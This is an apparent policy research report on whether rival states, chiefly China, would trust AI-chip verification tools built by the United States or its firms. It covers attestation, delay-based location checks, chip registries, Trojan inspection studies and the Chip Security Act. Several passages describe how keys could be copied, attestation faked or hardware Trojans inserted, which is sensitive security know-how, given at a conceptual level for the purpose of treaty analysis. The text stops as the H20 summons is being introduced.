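# Whether rival states would trust AI verification mechanisms that one country built unilaterally

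## Why it matters who builds a verification device

Verification is the process by which the parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. In arms control it has relied on satellite photographs, inspections, seals and measuring instruments. Researchers are now working out how it could work for artificial intelligence (AI), in case the United States and China ever agree to limit some uses of the technology. Much of their work proposes technical tools: functions inside AI chips, devices attached to the chips, and records of who owns them. American firms design the leading AI chips, so the United States or its companies would probably build many of these tools. Even if the tools worked perfectly, China might reject them as instruments of spying and sabotage, and they would then be of no use to an agreement.

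### A rule on AI chips and the need to check it

AI developers use large numbers of specialised chips for training and inference. Training produces a model from a large body of data and can occupy thousands of chips for months. Inference runs the finished model to answer users. A rule might therefore let a data centre keep serving existing models but forbid it to train a new and larger one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, would let states keep running existing services such as ChatGPT, provided that supervisors can confirm that nobody is using the chips for prohibited large-scale training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists other possible rules, including tests for dangerous capabilities before a model's wide release and limits on models specialised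 for military purposes. It argues that much of the checking would be the same in each case, because inspectors must first establish which models, data and code the chips ran.

Rivals would want to check that the other side is also holding back, because restraint by one side alone could leave it weaker without making anyone safer. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) quotes US Vice President JD Vance on a pause in dangerous AI development. Vance said he did not know whether a pause would be wise, partly because China might not pause as well.

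States already watch one another without permission, through satellites and spies. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that satellites can reliably detect data centres that draw about 10 megawatts or more, roughly the demand of 10,000 NVIDIA H100 chips. But a satellite image doesn't show whether the chips inside are training a model or serving customers. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) concludes that watching from outside is of limited use for verifying rules on computing, and that the state under inspection must take an active part. The evidence has to come from inside that state's data centres, so the equipment that gathers it has to be installed there.

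### Three families of tools

An on-chip mechanism is a function that the designer builds into an AI chip to record, report or limit what the chip does. One version would cut the chip's performance unless it periodically received a new licence. The broader term "hardware-enabled mechanism" also covers devices attached to the chip. An attestation scheme lets an inspector check a chip remotely. The chip sends a statement of its identity and the software it is running, signed with a secret key stored inside it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a variant that estimates a chip's location from how long it takes to respond to servers around the world. A registry lists AI chips with their identifiers and current owners. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares it to the accounts of nuclear material that the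 International Atomic Energy Agency relies on.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements and found a chip registry in seven and on-chip verification in four. Four also included kill switches, which let an outside party disable a chip. A government might hesitate to fill its data centres with such chips if a rival had designed them.

The industry that would supply the tools is small and lies mostly outside China. The American companies NVIDIA and Google design leading AI chips, as does Huawei in China. The Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures about 90 percent of the most advanced ones, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and one American company, Micron, make the fast memory for these chips. The Dutch firm ASML is the only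 maker of the machines that print their finest patterns. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to an owning company. It attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China.

A verification function built into an American chip would thus be a unilateral mechanism in a Chinese data centre, meaning one that a single side or its firms designed, made and keyed. Conversely, if a Chinese data centre used Huawei's chips, American inspectors would have to rely on reports from hardware that the inspected country had designed. Baker and colleagues count untrusted suppliers among the severe problems of on-chip verification and single out the US-China case.

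### The host, the inspector and the sealed meter

The host is the state or firm whose data centre or weapon is being inspected, and the inspector is the state or body that checks the host's compliance. Writers on computer security call them the prover and the verifier. In a reciprocal agreement, each state is host at home and inspector abroad. The inspector fears that the host will falsify the readings and hide a violation, while the host fears that the equipment will damage the facility or reveal secrets that the agreement does not cover.

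In nuclear arms control, authentication is the process by which the inspector gains confidence that verification equipment gives true and complete data and that nobody has tampered with it. Certification is the process by which the host gains confidence that the equipment is safe to use in its facility and will reveal nothing beyond what the parties agreed. Both definitions come from Brotz's *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*. On paper, the host's standard is stricter. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) observes that the host requires total confidence while the inspector requires only "appropriate" confidence, presumably because a state cannot take back a secret once it has leaked.

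Suppose two states agree to put a sealed electricity meter on the cable that feeds a hall of AI chips. The readings could reveal a large undeclared training run, because the hall would draw more power than the declared work can explain.

If the host supplies the meter, the inspector sees only a closed box and the number it displays. Software inside could lower every reading above a certain level. The host may know that its meter is accurate, having built and tested it, but it cannot pass that knowledge on to the inspector by supplying the meter.

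If the inspector supplies the meter, the inspector can trust the readings, but the host has a foreign device wired into its data centre. Harack and colleagues note that detailed measurements of power use can, under certain conditions, leak the data that a machine is processing, though totals over longer periods do not. A meter that secretly measured in fine detail and contained a small radio could be used to spy on the host, and a hidden switch could cut the data hall's power in a crisis. The sealed casing that protects the meter from tampering makes these risks worse because it also conceals what is inside.

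Taking the meter apart to certify it does not settle the dispute, because a host that does so can also alter it. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) raises this danger about the certification of arms control equipment. The inspector would then want to examine the meter again, which would give the host new grounds for suspicion. MacArthur and colleagues remark that both parties will typically want to be the last to have access. Buying an ordinary meter from a shop does not help much either. Brotz treats such equipment as belonging to whichever party last had sole control of it, so a commercial meter that has spent a week in the host's storeroom counts as the host's.

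Brotz reduces authentication and certification to one test: the equipment must do what the parties agreed and nothing else. Testing can do much to show that a device does what was agreed. Showing that it does nothing else requires proving an absence, which gets harder as the device gets more complex. In *Authenticating Treaty Processor Systems*, Brotz, Hymel and colleagues (2016) expected processors to be the most complex components of treaty equipment and therefore among the hardest for an inspector to authenticate. A power meter can be fairly simple, while an AI chip contains tens of billions of transistors.

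### Four kinds of control

The question of who "built" a tool is too coarse, because "built" covers several kinds of control that different parties can hold.

Whoever designs a verification device could include a backdoor, a hidden function that gives someone other than the owner access or control. The parties can reduce this risk by publishing the design or drawing it up together. MacArthur and colleagues propose that each side refuse any "black box" from the other, meaning any element it does not fully understand.

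The manufacturer of a verification device could depart from its design. Even a sound, public design therefore gives the parties little assurance unless they can confirm that the finished device matches it. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey that concluded that no single technique for checking chips during design and fabrication gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

Many chips accept only system software that an approved party has signed, so that party can change how the chip behaves long after the sale. Baker and colleagues note that this party is usually the vendor, but suggest that its authority could pass to an inspector chosen by the states involved. Licences allow similar arrangements. Harack and colleagues point out that the host could run the licensing system in full view of the inspector, who would then know which chips were running but could not stop them.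 This would make a considerable political difference without changing who made the chip.

Finally, being able to open a device, test it and take samples apart may help a great deal if the device is a meter. It helps much less with a finished chip of the most advanced kind, since Harack and colleagues know of no way to examine the whole structure without destroying it.

When a Chinese company buys an NVIDIA chip, these controls are split among several parties. The company owns the chip, houses it and can post guards around it. But an American firm designed it, a Taiwanese firm manufactured it, the vendor approves its system software, and the owner cannot see everything inside it. Physical possession therefore leaves most of the questions about the chip unanswered, although it matters a great deal for a meter. A joint mechanism, in which both sides take part in the design, manufacture or testing,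 could also be made in a single factory in one of the two countries, provided that the other side could watch the production and examine samples.

### Tools imposed and tools agreed

The United States already restricts exports of high-end AI chips to more than a dozen countries, and it could make a reporting function a condition of sale. A rival state could then take the chip as it came, do without it or try to smuggle in one that lacked the function. It would have no say in the design and no matching view into American data centres.

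Under a treaty, both sides have to accept the tool. MacArthur and colleagues write that the needs of host and inspector stay in balance because either party can veto the design and each will soon play the other's role. A host tempted to exploit its position knows that its own inspectors will soon be in the other country's facility. Neither restraint applies to a tool introduced through export rules. A state might therefore reject a chip function imposed as a condition of purchase but accept something similar as part of a bargain, though this inference is tentative.

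[Correction: the last sentence above is a drafting slip and should be deleted. The text continues from "as part of a bargain."]

The inference has limits. The hardware may be identical in both cases, and a government that has suspected a supplier for years will probably still suspect it after signing a treaty.

Who builds a verification device matters more if it can disable chips as well as report violations, because it then gives the inspector power over the host's economy. Baker and colleagues urge caution with tools that do both, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. They also see a possible benefit for buyers, since the United States might have less need for export bans on whole countries if it could verify how its exported chips were used. A buyer with no good alternative supplier might therefore tolerate an imposed tool to get the chips.

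### What kinds of evidence there are

No agreement between the United States and China has yet directly tested whether either would trust AI verification mechanisms that the other built alone. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In November their presidents agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Neither side explained how this would work in practice, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Any answer therefore has to rely on several kinds of indirect evidence.

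Technical analysis can establish which hidden functions a device could contain and which ones an inspection could rule out. The results limit how much confidence a rival could reasonably have in the device, but governments sometimes accept risks that engineers cannot rule out or refuse devices that engineers consider safe. China's conduct towards American chip mechanisms since 2025 is more direct evidence because it involves the relevant countries and technology. However, it concerns tools that Washington might impose, and it took place during a trade conflict.

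Older cases provide evidence that the recent ones lack. Governments have long had to decide whether to buy security products from foreign firms, and their decisions show whether access to a product's inner workings reduces suspicion. But a dissatisfied customer can usually switch suppliers, which a party to a treaty cannot easily do. In arms control, hostile states have allowed each other's instruments onto their territory under agreements that both had signed, though those instruments were far simpler than an AI chip. Nuclear powers have also developed equipment together, and those projects offer evidence on whether shared design removes distrust and how much time and effort it takes.

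Engineering can reduce the amount of trust that AI verification requires. Cankaya and colleagues, for example, specify a device for checking a data centre's traffic in which no single processor has to be trusted by both sides. The device exists only on paper, but they estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration model in a few months. Experts disagree about whether hardware-based verification between states is feasible at production scale. Specialists' estimates reported by the UN Scientific Advisory Board range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

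## What a rival must take on trust in a chip, an attestation scheme or a registry

NVIDIA already offers remote attestation on its data-centre chips as part of confidential computing, which lets a customer process secret data on a rented machine without exposing the data to the machine's operator. Before sending anything, the customer uses attestation to check that the distant chip is genuine and runs approved software. A treaty inspector would want to check much the same about chips in another state's data centre, so the existing product shows fairly precisely what China would have to believe about an American vendor and its government. Those beliefs depend on whether China is hosting American chips in its own data centres or inspecting data centres in the United States.

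### Remote attestation step by step

Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced together how attestation works on NVIDIA's H100 chip. It starts during manufacture, when a secret number unique to each chip, called the device identity key, is written into tiny fuses on the silicon. Nobody can alter the key afterwards, and apparently only one small security processor on the chip can read it. The processor and its key form the root of trust, on which all the chip's other security claims depend.

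A Chinese user would have to believe that nobody kept a copy of the chip's key. Flashbots' *ZTEE2 Supply Chains*, which covers such chips in general, estimates that as many as ten parties may gain access to a chip during production. Anyone with a copy of the key could impersonate the chip. If the real chip were in China, an American agency might use the copy to trick a user into sending the agency confidential data. The consequences would be worse for a Chinese inspector of an American data centre, because the host could produce flawless reports on an ordinary computer while the real chip did forbidden work.

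When the chip starts up, it loads firmware, the low-level software that controls the hardware. Before the firmware runs, a security processor checks that NVIDIA signed it. The chip also records a hash of the firmware, a short number that changes if anyone alters any part of the code. Both user and inspector would have to trust that the circuit that computes the hash works as NVIDIA describes, because a chip with a hidden function could report the approved hash whatever it was running.

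Rivals would also have to believe that the approved firmware is harmless, because a hash identifies software without revealing what it does. Outsiders can only partly check this, because NVIDIA has published only some of the code. Gu and colleagues found most of the relevant components closed and had to infer their roles by intercepting messages between NVIDIA's software and the chip. A company talk and NVIDIA's patents attributed attestation to different processors on the chip, and the researchers could not settle the exact technical details. They judged that the difference did not matter for security, since both processors lie inside the trusted part of the chip, but this would do little to reassure a government that distrusted the whole chip.

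The chip then issues a report that, as *EnclaveX* (2026) explains, contains the measurements and a random number, which stops anyone from passing off an old report as a new one. The chip signs the report with a temporary attestation key that it generates at start-up, and it certifies that key with its permanent identity key. The signature shows that whoever made the report had the right key. To conclude that the chip made it, an inspector has to assume that the key never left the chip.

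A Chinese inspector would have to trust that the American host had neither received a key from the vendor nor extracted one. That is a large assumption when the host is a state with years of undisturbed access to the hardware. The security model that Gu and colleagues describe for NVIDIA's system excludes attacks in which someone opens the chip's package and probes inside. They note that such attacks are difficult and would probably ruin the chip, but a state could accept losing many chips. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (Bellemare, 2024) describes current secure chip environments in general as unprotected against physical attack.

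Lastly, the inspector needs a reason to accept the key itself. A certificate provides this, as a signed statement that the key belongs to a genuine device. NVIDIA (2026) describes the chain of certificates for one of its network switches. A root authority, which NVIDIA runs and which certifies itself, certifies an authority at the company's headquarters. The headquarters authority certifies one for each manufacturing facility, and the facility's authority certifies the key in the device. The company's AI chips follow the same principle. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) confirms that attestation on the Blackwell generation, which succeeded the H100's, still leads back to the manufacturer.

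The inspector also has to check with the vendor whether any of these certificates have been revoked. *EnclaveX* describes doing this through an online NVIDIA service. The inspector then compares the measurements in the report with reference values for approved firmware. NVIDIA publishes these values for each version of its drivers and firmware, according to a page by the internet standards body IETF. In a typical arrangement that Intel documents, Intel's service checks the main processor and NVIDIA's service checks the AI chip. A data centre in China that used this arrangement would depend on two American companies to confirm that its machines were genuine.

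To trust a chip's certificate, China would have to believe that NVIDIA had never certified a key held outside a genuine chip and would not do so under government orders. Cryptography offers no protection against this, because a false certificate issued by NVIDIA itself would pass every test. China would also have to believe that NVIDIA would not revoke certificates for political reasons. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists good, revoked and unknown as the possible results for a certificate. If Washington ordered a revocation during a crisis, compliant chips in China would start to fail attestation, which could look like a treaty violation.

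Attestation therefore requires the inspector to trust the vendor instead of the host. Commercial customers generally accept this because they trust NVIDIA more than they trust the operator of a rented machine. It is less attractive to China because the American vendor and an American host answer to the same government.

### Location checks by signal delay

NVIDIA's attestation does not reveal where a chip is, as *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out. A chip could pass every test above after smugglers had moved it to another country. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposes to check location by timing. Servers in several regions would periodically send each chip a short message and wait for the answer. No signal can travel faster than light, so the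 delay sets an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

The division by two is there because the signal covers the distance twice.

Suppose a server in Singapore gets a chip's reply 8 milliseconds after sending a query. Light covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond in a vacuum, so the chip is at most 300 × 8 ÷ 2 = 1,200 kilometres away. China's island province of Hainan is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip cannot be there or anywhere on the mainland. A cautious inspector would use the vacuum speed in case the host had a radio link, although light covers only about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, which would reduce the limit to 800 kilometres.

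If the answer took 14 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 2,100 kilometres from the server, and the test could no longer rule out Hainan. The chip might still be very close to the server, because slow network equipment or computing a signature could account for the extra time. Each millisecond of such delay adds 150 kilometres to the maximum distance.

The bound has an advantage for rivals because it rests on physics, not on anyone's honesty. A host can delay an answer to make a chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem nearer. Timing is therefore good at exposing false claims that a chip is close to a server, and the design in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* likewise uses location evidence to reject claims that do not fit. But the inspector would need a server nearby to confirm that a chip is inside a declared building in China. A delay of 0.2 milliseconds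 would place the chip within 30 kilometres of that server. The server would be a foreign device on the host's territory, so it would raise the same dispute as the sealed electricity meter.

The physics behind a location check also doesn't establish which chip answered. The chip has to sign its answer with its secret key, or any computer near the server could reply in its place. A location check therefore depends on the same keys and certificates as attestation, and someone who copied the key could have another computer answer from a location that raises no suspicion.

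China's main objection as host might be to how others could use the chips' answers. Whoever operates several servers can narrow down a chip's location by combining their limits, and can watch for chips that move or stop answering, although CNAS presents the method as an unintrusive way to establish a chip's country without revealing its precise position. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that reliable location reports could help the United States find chips in countries under export controls and deactivate them. China raised suspicions of this kind with NVIDIA in 2025. A Chinese official who read such proposals could object to the location function itself without believing in a secret backdoor.

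### What a registry depends on

A registry relies less on the chip itself and more on the people who keep the records. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a scheme that records every new AI chip at the factory and tracks it through testing and packaging until it is installed in a monitored data centre. They think this is technically sufficient today to bring new chips under control. Few companies can make the chips, their memory and their packaging, so the registry could draw on only a handful of sources. Koopmanschap and Barten also judge that nobody can currently build a secret factory for the most advanced chips.

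Companies could make the records harder to forge by signing them. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Infusing Trust Into The Supply Chain*, Tom Katsioulas of Archon Design Solutions recommends that each company handling a chip issue a certificate that refers to the previous one. An outsider could then trace the chip from silicon wafer to finished circuit board. Katsioulas says these certificates would follow the chip designer's requirements, so for an NVIDIA chip, an American company would decide much of what the registry contained.

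The concentration of the chip industry makes a registry practical, but it also makes the registry easier for one side to check than the other. Washington could compare China's declared purchases of American chips with sales figures from NVIDIA and TSMC. Beijing would have to rely on the same companies, neither of which is Chinese, for the size of the American stock, and would have little means of checking their figures. The position would be reversed for Huawei's chips, because American inspectors would depend on records from Chinese factories.

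A correct registry entry can also go out of date. CNAS describes a reported case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia and ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller. The smuggler installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, then shipped them to China. A registry that inspected each site only once would have listed the chips as being in Malaysia.

Giving a rival access to the registry could also put the host at risk. A complete list of chips with their owners and addresses would show how much AI capacity the host had, where it was and which sites mattered most. A rival could use it to plan sanctions, espionage or even strikes. The parties could limit this risk by keeping the entries sealed. For data-centre traffic, Cankaya and colleagues propose that the host give the inspector only hashes, and reveal the underlying records when the inspector challenges particular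 ones. A registry could probably work similarly, with the host giving the inspector a hash of every entry in advance. The host would not have to disclose the whole list, and could not change an entry after the inspector had picked it.

With random checks of this kind, an inspector can detect misreporting among a million registered chips without examining them all. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, an inspector who checks *k* records at random has a 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* chance of finding at least one false record. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks would detect misreporting in 0.1 percent of records with 96 percent probability, however many records there were.

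Inspectors who check a sample of chips from the registry can find false entries but not chips that were left out. To find omissions inside a declared data centre, they have to choose machines on the floor and look them up in the registry. To find undeclared data centres, they would need evidence from outside the registry. They could compare the number of registered chips with the output of the memory and packaging companies, if those companies gave them access to their records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that infrared images can reveal the heat of a hidden site and that electricity use can expose large clusters. It cautions that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and that no published study has measured how often they would raise a false alarm.

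Chips already in use are harder to account for. CNAS observed in 2024 that neither exporters nor the US Commerce Department could reliably tell who held AI chips after export. The untraced chips in Epoch AI's count suggest that this gap remains large. A registry would have to begin with each state's own declaration of its stock, which a rival could not check against a complete factory record for these older chips.

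### Looking for hidden functions inside a chip

If China could take an American chip apart and confirm that it contained nothing unwanted, many of these worries would shrink. Researchers have tested how well such inspection works by searching chips for hardware Trojans, which are malicious changes made during design or manufacture.

The best-known experiment, *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Kison and colleagues, 2023), compared four real chips with their design files. The chips came from successive manufacturing generations, labelled 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres, with smaller numbers for finer structures. One team member had designed the chips before the study, and Trojans could not be added to finished silicon. The team changed the design files instead, creating 40 mismatches between the files and the chips. The searchers did not know what the changes were or where to find them.

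Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* describes how researchers prepared the chips chemically and mechanically, then took several thousand pictures of their lowest layers with an electron microscope. Software compared the pictures with the design files one standard cell at a time. These cells are the small building blocks that carry out a chip's logic. The search found 37 of the 40 changes, including every one on the three older chips. It missed three on the 28-nanometre chip, where a speck of dust could hide a whole row of cells. It also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells, or roughly one in 3,000.

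Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), a team that included three of the original researchers, reanalysed the same images in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*. They developed a more robust way to compare cells and retested the 24 changes in which one standard cell had replaced another. They found all 24, while the earlier method had found 21. Preparatory image processing for the 28-nanometre chip took about 20 hours on a laptop, and a person then needed two to four hours to review the results.

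| Chip generation | Replacements found, 2023 | Replacements found, 2026 | False alarms, 2023 | False alarms, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 | more than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 11 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 343 | 91 |

The rise at 65 nanometres came from bright flaws in the images, which the new software often mistook for parts of the cells. Dorschel and colleagues recommend using both methods together.

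Dorschel and colleagues also found, in all four generations, cells that do different things but look nearly or exactly the same in the images. The 28-nanometre chip had five such pairs that their method could not tell apart. The original 24 changes happened not to involve the hardest cases, so a perfect score on them does not mean that the method would catch everything. They expect the problem to grow as structures shrink, and leading AI chips have much finer structures than any of the four. More elaborate microscopy could separate some of the pairs, but they expect it to be costly and difficult across a whole chip. The designer could instead leave out the confusing cells, which they found barely affects performance or area, but this requires the designer's cooperation.

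Checking a chip as large as an AI chip would also produce many false alarms. The H100 has 80 billion transistors. If it contained a billion standard cells, the 2023 error rate would produce over 300,000 false alarms for a single chip, and a person would have to resolve each one. Better software would reduce this number, as it did over three years for the 28-nanometre chip, but the work would remain considerable.

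A more basic limit is that both studies assume the design can be trusted and the danger comes from the factory or from someone who tampers with the files on the way there. If so, a perfect match between chip and design file would show that the chip is safe. With an NVIDIA chip, China would worry about the design instead, because an American company designs the chip and a manufacturer in Taiwan makes it. A backdoor in the design would also be in the file, so the chip would match the file exactly. China would not normally have the file anyway.

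In *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, 23 chip designers in four teams tried to protect layouts for the newer 7-nanometre generation against three expert attackers. Even the best-defended layouts still had some weakness the attackers could exploit. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) notes that the most conclusive inspections generally destroy the chip and are too slow for modern supply-chain volumes. Cheaper electrical tests leave the chip intact but may miss a change that does not affect its normal behaviour.

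*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviews the whole process of making a chip, from design to fabrication. Cankaya and colleagues cite it for the point that no single technique gives enough protection. They say the threats it covers include malicious circuit designs bought from other companies, changes to the chemical make-up of transistors, and the substitution of a different piece of silicon during packaging. Nobody can repair any of these after the chip is in service.

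Ilhan and colleagues recommend several layers of checks, with the strictest reserved for the chips whose compromise would do the most harm, and suggest that neutral third-party bodies carry out the verification. They want states to be able to measure their confidence in a chip instead of assuming it. This would suit a treaty better than a search for certainty, though a host that demands total confidence might still refuse to certify a device.

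The United States also worries about its own chip supply. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025), from NIST, the US standards agency, examines how several suppliers might work together to insert a Trojan into a chip. According to the paper, most chip designers now rely on factories abroad, especially for the most advanced products. If the United States cannot assume that chips designed by its own companies are free of tampering, it can hardly expect China to assume so.

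### Open designs, reproducible builds and random samples

Supporters of hardware verification can reply that these experiments tested closed products, and that an agreement could require more openness through three measures that address different doubts. The vendor could publish the chip's design so that the rival's engineers could look for backdoors. It could also publish the firmware's source code and make the build reproducible, which means that anyone who compiles the code gets exactly the same file. The rival could then take apart randomly chosen chips from each delivery to confirm that they match the design.

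Outsiders can find possible security weaknesses in a published design. In *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*, Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026) examined an AI accelerator whose design NVIDIA had released as open source. They used an automated AI workflow to study the block that receives configuration commands, propose possible threats and write tests. In simulation, 30 of 31 test commands reached the accelerator's inner units without any check on the sender's authority. The other went to an address with no unit behind it.

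The surrounding chip might perform the missing check, so the finding does not prove that there is a backdoor or even a flaw in a finished product. Hasan and colleagues limit their conclusion to that one block. Still, the case shows that outsiders can question a vendor's design without the vendor's help, and AI tools are likely to make such reviews much faster. Checking an entire AI chip for unwanted functions would be much harder, because engineers would have to understand how all its blocks work together.

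A company would be reluctant to disclose the complete design of its best product, especially to the country where its main competitors are based, but it might agree to publish the design of a small security component. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports a recommendation to use the open designs OpenTitan and Caliptra for the root of trust in flexHEG, a proposed guard processor that would supervise an AI chip. Reviewers can study such a component in much more depth than a whole chip. But if the design of the AI chip around it stays secret, the host still has to take most of the silicon on trust.

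A hash alone doesn't show what firmware does, but reproducible builds largely solve this problem. If Chinese engineers compiled the published firmware themselves and got the hash in the attestation report, they would know which source code corresponded to the approved version, and they could read it. They would still have to trust the circuit that measured the firmware. Hardware has no equivalent test, because a finished chip cannot produce a hash of its own transistors.

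Random sampling lets a rival check the physical chips. The formula for registry checks applies here too, adjusted for imperfect inspection. If a fraction *p* of the chips contains a hidden change, and the laboratory recognises the change with probability *q*, then dismantling *k* chips finds it with probability 1 − (1 − *pq*)^*k*. With 1 percent of chips altered and a perfect laboratory, 300 samples give a 95 percent chance of discovery. If the laboratory recognises the change only half the time, the chance falls to 78 percent.

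How much sampling helps depends on the kind of attack. A backdoor in the common design would be present in every sample, so the only difficulty would be recognising it. If someone altered only ten chips in a delivery of 100,000, dismantling 300 would find one about 3 percent of the time at best. Altering a few chips could be enough to spy on one important site, but it would do little to disable a country's data centres or falsify reports across thousands of machines. Sampling is therefore most useful against large-scale deception, which a treaty would most need to exclude.

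The two sides would also have to agree on who dismantles the chips. The vendor's government might suspect the laboratory of falsely reporting a Trojan for political reasons, or of stealing the design. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, an online proposal, would test the laboratory by mixing altered chips into its samples. It does not say what should happen if the laboratory misses one of these or reports a Trojan in a chip that was supposed to be clean, though it suggests analyzing the chips in public, like a vote recount. Methods that do not destroy the chip would ease the problem. According to Dorschel and colleagues, however, X-ray imaging at the necessary resolution still needs a particle accelerator, and infrared imaging shows less detail.

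### Firmware updates and control of keys

Even a flawless inspection only shows the state of a chip at the time, and the vendor's later firmware updates can change how it behaves. But refusing all updates would be risky. Gu and colleagues list many security flaws that required prompt updates in the AMD and Intel processors that NVIDIA's system relies on.

The vendor can also put pressure on an owner who doesn't update. NVIDIA's attestation service can report that the company has revoked the certificate for an older driver's reference values, so an owner who kept a version that Chinese engineers had examined might start to fail attestation. CNAS goes further and proposes licences that expire with use, and lists as an advantage that they would force owners to keep updating. It says some chip companies already sell licences that let them deactivate certain features remotely. These functions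 have ordinary commercial uses, but in a crisis they could work as a kill switch without any hidden circuit.

Reproducible builds would also help with updates. The parties could agree that no update takes effect until both have compiled and studied it. A chip that accepted only updates signed by both governments would enforce this rule, but either government could then block an urgent repair.

The keys are harder to deal with because inspection cannot reveal who knows them. Taking a chip apart may show that its key is stored where the design says, but not whether someone at the factory copied it. Owners can reduce this risk by adding a secret of their own after delivery. According to the Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes hardware designs, Caliptra allows this by deriving a new identity key from the chip's factory secret and a random value that the operator programs into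 it. An attacker who had stolen only the factory secret could not reproduce the new key. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes a more limited option on the company's BlueField-3 network device, which has room for customers' certificates alongside NVIDIA's own.

For China as host, such a key would be a clear improvement, because an American agency with the factory records could no longer impersonate its chips. It might suit an American inspector less, because the host would issue the certificate and the inspector would need other proof that the key is inside a genuine chip and not in a computer the host controls. The obvious proof is the factory certificate, but that again depends on the vendor. The two governments could instead send representatives to watch the keys being installed, or each contribute part of the secret. Either arrangement would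 have to be in place before the chips went into service, and the vendor would have to design the chips for it.

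## How China has responded to American chip mechanisms

In May 2025, members of the US Congress proposed making location checks a legal condition for exporting advanced AI chips. China's actions since then are the closest thing to a direct test of how a rival treats a unilateral mechanism, although no US law required such a mechanism during that time.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act on 9 May 2025 to curb chip smuggling, and House members from both parties followed with a matching bill on 15 May. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) estimates that tens of thousands of AI chips a year slipped past American export controls, and Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) describes the House bill as a response to reports of chips reaching China.

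PC Gamer's *US senator announces a bill requiring geotracking in high end GPUs* quotes the Senate bill, which would have directed the Commerce Department to require a location check on export-controlled AI chips. Exporters would also have had to tell the department's Bureau of Industry and Security if a chip was diverted or tampered with. The controlled categories included the RTX 4090, an NVIDIA graphics card for video games.

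Representative Bill Foster, the Illinois Democrat who sponsored the House bill, had first also wanted to stop chips from starting up without a proper licence, which would have been a kill switch, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. The Act postponed such measures. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that functions such as slowing a chip down would have to wait for a feasibility study. The Commerce Department would also have to ensure that the required mechanisms did not create weaknesses that attackers could exploit. CSIS points out that the draft does not explain what should happen if a chip's owner fakes the signals.

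The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a more flexible version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Its definition of a "chip security mechanism" covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The Commerce Department would have up to a year after the Act became law to require at least one of about four options, including location signals and periodic audits at the customer's site. Rehman objects that periodic audits would give smugglers time to move chips before the auditors arrived, and argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice.

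This version would apply to covered chips sent to any foreign country or moved within one. The mechanism could therefore be inside chips that Chinese companies imported legally, and it would be inside chips in countries such as Malaysia, where it would be meant to keep the chips from reaching China.

### The summons over the H20

NVIDIA designed the H20 chip for Chinese customers and kept its performance below the limits in American export rules. The US government stopped the sales in April 2025, then said in mid-July that it would license them again. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA.

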